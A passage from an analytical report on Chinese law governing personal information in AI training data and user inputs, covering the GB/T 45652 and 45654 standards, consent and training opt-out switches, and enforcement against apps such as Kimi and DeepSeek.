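The check would therefore almost certainly catch a provider that trained on a large stolen database without filtering it, but a provider with 100,000 unlawful items would pass two times out of three.

These figures assume random draws and an assessor who recognises every unlawful item. The second assumption is generous because an assessor can see that a page contains a name, but may not be able to tell whether the person published it or later objected, or whether training is within a reasonable scope. If assessors recognised only half of the unlawful items, the probability of missing a share of 0.1% would rise from 1.8% to about 14%.

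The smaller sample, drawn from data known to contain personal information, can reveal much more. If 1% of those items lacked a legal ground, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 tries. This part of the check depends on the provider to identify the personal information in its data, so a provider that never looked is less likely to be caught by it.

Honest developers face a difficulty because ordinary web pages are full of names. Whether their data passes depends largely on the disputed ground for using public information. Many of those pages would pass under Zhang's broad reading of that ground, but under Ning's narrower reading, a random sample of 4,000 web pages would probably contain at least one failure.

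### Two discrepancies in the texts

The translation of GB/T 45654 by CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, may mislead English readers about clause 4.2.3, which covers personal information in training data. It says a provider must obtain consent "and comply with other circumstances as stipulated by laws and administrative regulations", but the Chinese text uses 或者, which means "or". CSET uses "or" in its translation of Appendix B, but its introductory note repeats the stricter version, describing procedures to keep personal information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. With "and", consent would always be necessary, and the public-information ground would be useless for training.

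The other discrepancy is in the Chinese text of GB/T 45652. Clause 5.1(f) accepts consent or another legal ground, but under the corresponding test in clause 7.2.1, assessors look only for a record that the person gave authorisation. A developer that lawfully relies on public information has no such record, so it would fail the test despite meeting the requirement. The rules on fine-tuning data are similarly inconsistent. Clause 6.1(a) applies the more flexible rule in clause 5.1 to collection, but clause 6.2(b) requires authorisation for any personal information that remains after filtering.

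This is probably careless drafting. A recommended standard can't remove a legal ground that the PIPL provides, and the reference method in GB/T 45654 accepts either kind of proof. Still, an assessor following the list in 7.2.1 may mark a missing authorisation as a failure. Providers that rely on public information would be wise to keep a written record of where they found it, why they consider the use reasonable and how they handle objections.

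### Enforcement

CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements of GB/T 45654 are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration in the Chinese AI industry". Evidence from 2026 shows that regulators enforce the duty to file, but there is little public sign that they check whether providers have a legal basis for using personal information in training data.

On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the first phase targeted missing filings and unsafe training data practices, among other problems. Zhu and Lü report that regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products in that phase, including websites, apps and agents. They also describe a company that connected its product to a filed model and assumed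 that it needed no procedure of its own. Local inspectors disagreed and required the company to correct this. The total covers many kinds of violation, so it does not measure how many providers had unlawful training data.

In September, the CAC published results from the second phase in *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). It said that the providers of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie were strictly screening the content of their raw training material. But that phase focused on harmful output, and all seven groups of cases that the CAC publicised concerned content, accounts or apps, such as fake disaster footage and impersonation of public figures. None involved personal information in training data. The PIPL penalty against a seller of AI training data shows that regulators can act on the issue, though that case concerned a supplier rather than a filing.

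Between January and October 2026, after both standards had taken effect, 497 more services completed the filing procedure. This might mean that providers can meet the requirements, or that officials apply them leniently. The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of rejected applications or any test results.

Officials probably depend heavily on what providers report about themselves. Yi and Yang describe regulators as short of staff and resources, with unclear divisions of authority. They also find that the existing standards don't cover the data's whole life cycle, fit together poorly and aren't implemented well enough. They propose a separate standard for assessing the data risks of generative AI, with reports that regulators could review and follow over time.

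## Collecting and using what people type into an AI service

The Framework's entry on illegal collection also covers a service's interaction with its users. Chinese law sets different requirements for reading what a user types, keeping it, and training a model on it. Suppose a job seeker uploads a CV and asks a chatbot to shorten it. The service has to read the CV, and it may keep the conversation so that the user can return to it. Months later, the company may also use the CV to train its next model.

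The PIPL's contract ground probably covers reading the CV, because the service can't shorten the CV without reading it. It can also cover keeping a chat history that the user wants, though Article 19 limits storage to the shortest time the purpose requires. It doesn't cover training, so the provider needs consent to train on the text unless it anonymises the text first.

In April 2026 Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reportedly showed one user's CV to another, including the person's name, phone number and work history. The account comes from *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. If Moonshot AI mixed up stored files, it failed to protect the data it kept. If the model had memorised the CV in training, the company would also have to show that it was allowed to use the CV for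 training.

### Article 11 of the Interim Measures

Under Article 11, providers must protect what users type and the records of their use. They may not:

- collect unnecessary personal information
- unlawfully keep inputs and usage records that could identify the user
- unlawfully give inputs and usage records to others

They must also promptly handle people's requests to see, copy, correct, supplement or delete their personal information.

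Which data is necessary depends on the function. A chatbot needs a user's location to describe the weather nearby, but not to translate a letter. Article 11 bans keeping and sharing user data only when this is done "unlawfully", so the limits depend on other laws, mainly the PIPL, and chat histories are not banned outright. Article 11 doesn't mention training. The requirement for a legal ground to train on user data comes from Article 7, which covers all training data.

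Providers also have to monitor inputs for reasons users may not expect. Under GB/T 45654, they must screen what people type for illegal or unhealthy content and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter it. Even if the model runs on the user's own phone, the provider must keep safety logs and make it possible to upload or export them.

Many people use a model through another company's app. In its English privacy policy of 10 February, DeepSeek (2026) leaves developers who build on its platform to tell their own users how their apps handle personal data. A patient who uses a clinic's app built on DeepSeek would therefore need to read the policy of the company that runs the app.

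### Authorisation records and the off switch

GB/T 45654 contains two separate duties for providers that train on user inputs. One, in clause 4.1.3(d), is to have a record of the user's authorisation. The English translation of the Standardization Administration of China text says "should", but the Chinese text uses 应 ("shall"), so a provider must have this record to conform. The clause covers all inputs, personal or not, so a provider that trains on a request for a poem about autumn needs a record for that too.

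Clause 6.3 of the standard requires providers to give users a convenient way to stop their inputs from being used for training, such as a setting or a voice command. The standard's example of a convenient setting is one that users can reach from the main screen in no more than four clicks. Providers must also tell users prominently whether they collect user inputs for training and how to turn this off.

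Assessors who follow the standard's reference method also try the switch and check that the displayed status changes to "not collecting". This would catch a switch that doesn't change the displayed status, but the method doesn't require assessors to trace whether new conversations still reach the training set. Clause 6.3 also doesn't specify whether the switch may be on by default or what happens to conversations from before the user turned it off.

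### What Kimi, DeepSeek and others tell their users

The table compares Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) with DeepSeek's policy. The entries on DeepSeek's training default and its switch come from other sources, discussed below.

| | Kimi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Date of policy | In effect since 4 August 2026 | Updated 10 February 2026 (English version) |
| Training on inputs | Yes, after de-identification | Yes, by default |
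| How to refuse | Contact customer service, which verifies the user's identity | Turn off a switch in the settings |
| How long inputs are kept | As long as the service's purposes require | As long as the user has an account |
| Information about other people | The user must have their authorisation | Users should not enter sensitive data about anyone |

Kimi probably falls short of clause 6.3 if users can refuse the use of their data for training only through customer service, because writing to the company and proving their identity is much less convenient than four clicks. The app may have a training switch that the policy doesn't mention. Kimi also has a separate setting for its memory feature, which uses facts from earlier conversations in later replies to the same user.

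DeepSeek may train on inputs and outputs by default, according to *DeepSeek Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026), published by a privacy company. BAA Atlas' *Does DeepSeek train on your data?*, a less established source, describes how to reach the switch: users open the sidebar, click the three dots beside their name, then "Settings", then "Data". That is exactly four clicks. The standard counts only the clicks needed to reach the option, so it excludes the fifth, which turns off "Improve the model for everyone". BAA Atlas adds that the switch doesn't affect earlier conversations. To exclude those, users have to email DeepSeek and specify the chats.

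The position is less clear for developers who send text to DeepSeek through its API. *DeepSeek API 会用我的数据训练模型吗?*, a post on the personal blog cncsmonster, found that the API terms neither permit nor rule out training, and that there is no switch for opting out. GB/T 45654 also covers services offered through an API, so if DeepSeek trained on this text, it would need to provide a way to refuse.

For users in Europe, DeepSeek bases training partly on its "legitimate interests", a ground that it cannot use under the PIPL.

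Qwen and Doubao, the chatbots of Alibaba and ByteDance, are harder to compare. Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, in effect since 13 December 2025, sets rules for users and doesn't address training on their inputs, so it doesn't show whether Alibaba trains on them. Hu (2024) reports in *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* that ByteDance changed Doubao's privacy policy in March 2024 to explicitly cover dialogue content and search text. That change concerned collection, and the policy may have changed again since.

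### Does a switch that starts in the "on" position amount to consent?

A provider could argue that users consent to training on what they type if they accept a policy that describes it, see a notice that it is on, and do not turn it off. This argument holds only if the user's choice is explicit, informed and voluntary.

The provider's best evidence of an explicit choice is the click on "agree" at registration. Clause 6.3 also requires a way to turn training off, which suggests that some services were expected to have it on by default. But the click accepts a long policy covering dozens of matters, and a user who leaves the training switch alone has not taken any action. The *淘宝移动研发套件SDK隐私政策*, the privacy policy for a software toolkit from Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, requires outside developers to let users choose for themselves and forbids consent through a box ticked by default.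 A training switch that is on by default works much like such a box.

Whether users are informed depends on where the provider puts the notice. A paragraph deep in a privacy policy probably isn't enough to tell them that the company trains on their messages and where to stop it, but one sentence above the chat box could be. *我国生成式人工智能App隐私政策研究* (2025), a study of the privacy policies of nine Chinese generative AI apps, found that poor readability, weak compliance and low transparency were common. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that people confide illnesses and money worries to five chatbots, including DeepSeek, though most will never read the fine print.

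A provider can argue most convincingly that users freely choose to let it train on their data when the setting is easy to find and the service works equally well with training turned off. Article 16 of the PIPL bars the provider from refusing service to people who decline, because a chatbot can answer a question without training on it. Moonshot AI asks people who disagree with any part of its policy not to use its products, and treats use as agreement to all of it. Users can object to training later, but refusing takes far more effort than accepting.

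The argument is weakest for sensitive information, such as details of an illness. This information needs separate consent, but the switch was already on before the user typed it. Consent is also hard to establish for children under 14. Moonshot AI's policy requires a parent's or guardian's consent, but the company acknowledges that it cannot accurately identify minors.

On balance, a switch the user has left untouched is poor evidence of consent. The switch is better understood as a way to withdraw consent, which Article 15 requires companies to make convenient. The standard separately requires an authorisation record, which supports this reading, but it doesn't define authorisation, and a provider might present its log of clicks on "agree" as that record. A provider has a much better case, at least for ordinary text, if it asks a specific question about training at sign-up and records the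 answer. The law-firm article published by XJTLU likewise advises providers to tell users about training and let them agree or refuse beforehand.

Providers don't need consent to use anonymised text, and they may argue that removing identifying details is enough to qualify. Moonshot AI promises to train only on text that is "strictly de-identified, and cannot be used to re-identify any specific individual". DeepSeek's terms, as cncsmonster quotes them, contain nearly the same promise. Text that met this description would count as anonymised. But a CV without a name still lists employers, dates and a university, and a former colleague might recognise whose it is. Even if anonymisation succeeded, a provider following GB/T 45654 would still need the authorisation record and the off switch.

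### When a user types in someone else's medical details

Suppose a woman types her father's diagnosis and medicines into a chatbot and asks whether the medicines are safe to take together. The PIPL applies to the provider, which now holds sensitive information about her father, who may never have heard of the service. Article 72 exempts the woman because she is handling personal information for personal or family affairs.

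The provider would struggle to find a legal ground even for answering the daughter's question. Her father has no contract with the provider, he hasn't consented, and his diagnosis isn't public. In an emergency, the ground for protecting life and health would apply. Otherwise, the provider could argue that it processes the information on the daughter's behalf and only as she instructs, much as a translation bureau handles a client's letter. That is a reasonable argument for answering her, and a strict reading of the law would make most chatbots unlawful whenever their users mentioned a relative's health. But the argument doesn't justify using the father's details for the provider's own purposes.

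For training, the provider would need the father's separate consent. The daughter can't give it through her settings, and terms that make her responsible for getting permission don't replace it. Moonshot AI has such a term, and Alibaba forbids Qwen's users to use other people's personal data without lawful consent. These terms may let a company blame or suspend the user, but the father never agreed to them. DeepSeek asks users not to enter sensitive data, but that doesn't provide the father's consent either, and many people will ask about their relatives' health anyway. The safest course is to keep conversations with medical details out of the training set, even if the user's settings allow training.

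If a doctor enters a patient's records into a chatbot at work, the family exemption doesn't apply, so the hospital needs its own legal ground for giving the records to the chatbot company.

### Enforcement against AI apps

In May 2025 the police-affiliated National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 apps for illegally collecting and using personal data. MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025) and the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) both report that the list included Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, a chatbot from the AI company Zhipu. Testers found the violations in apps on the Yingyongbao app store between 16 April and 15 May.

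The center alleged that Kimi gathered personal information with no direct link to its functions, which Article 11 forbids, and that Zhipu Qingyan collected more than users had authorised. Other apps on the list, including AI companions and video editors, had not itemised what they collected and how they used it. Being named in the notice exposed the companies publicly but was not a fine. Kimi remained in operation, and Moonshot AI's current policy refers users to an itemised list of the information it collects, though the notice may not be the reason.

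Regulators published similar notices under a 2025 campaign by the CAC, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. One notice, reported in Huanqiu's *违法违规收集使用个人信息 54款移动应用被通报*, listed 54 apps. Of these, 29 had published no rules on collection and use, and nearly all of those were parking services. Zhitong Finance (2026) reported in January that 71 more apps had failed tests by the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center. The campaign's phrase for these violations, 违法违规收集使用个人信息, is close to the Framework's name for the risk, so officials may think of ordinary app inspections when they read the entry.

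The allegations reported from these notices concern what apps collect and disclose, and none concerns training a model on users' conversations. The PIPL penalty against a seller of AI training data did concern training, but that company supplied other businesses. This may be partly because training is harder to inspect. An inspector can install an app on a test phone and see which permissions it requests and what data it sends, but needs the company's internal records, including the authorisation records that GB/T 45654 requires, to find out whether a conversation ended up in a training set.
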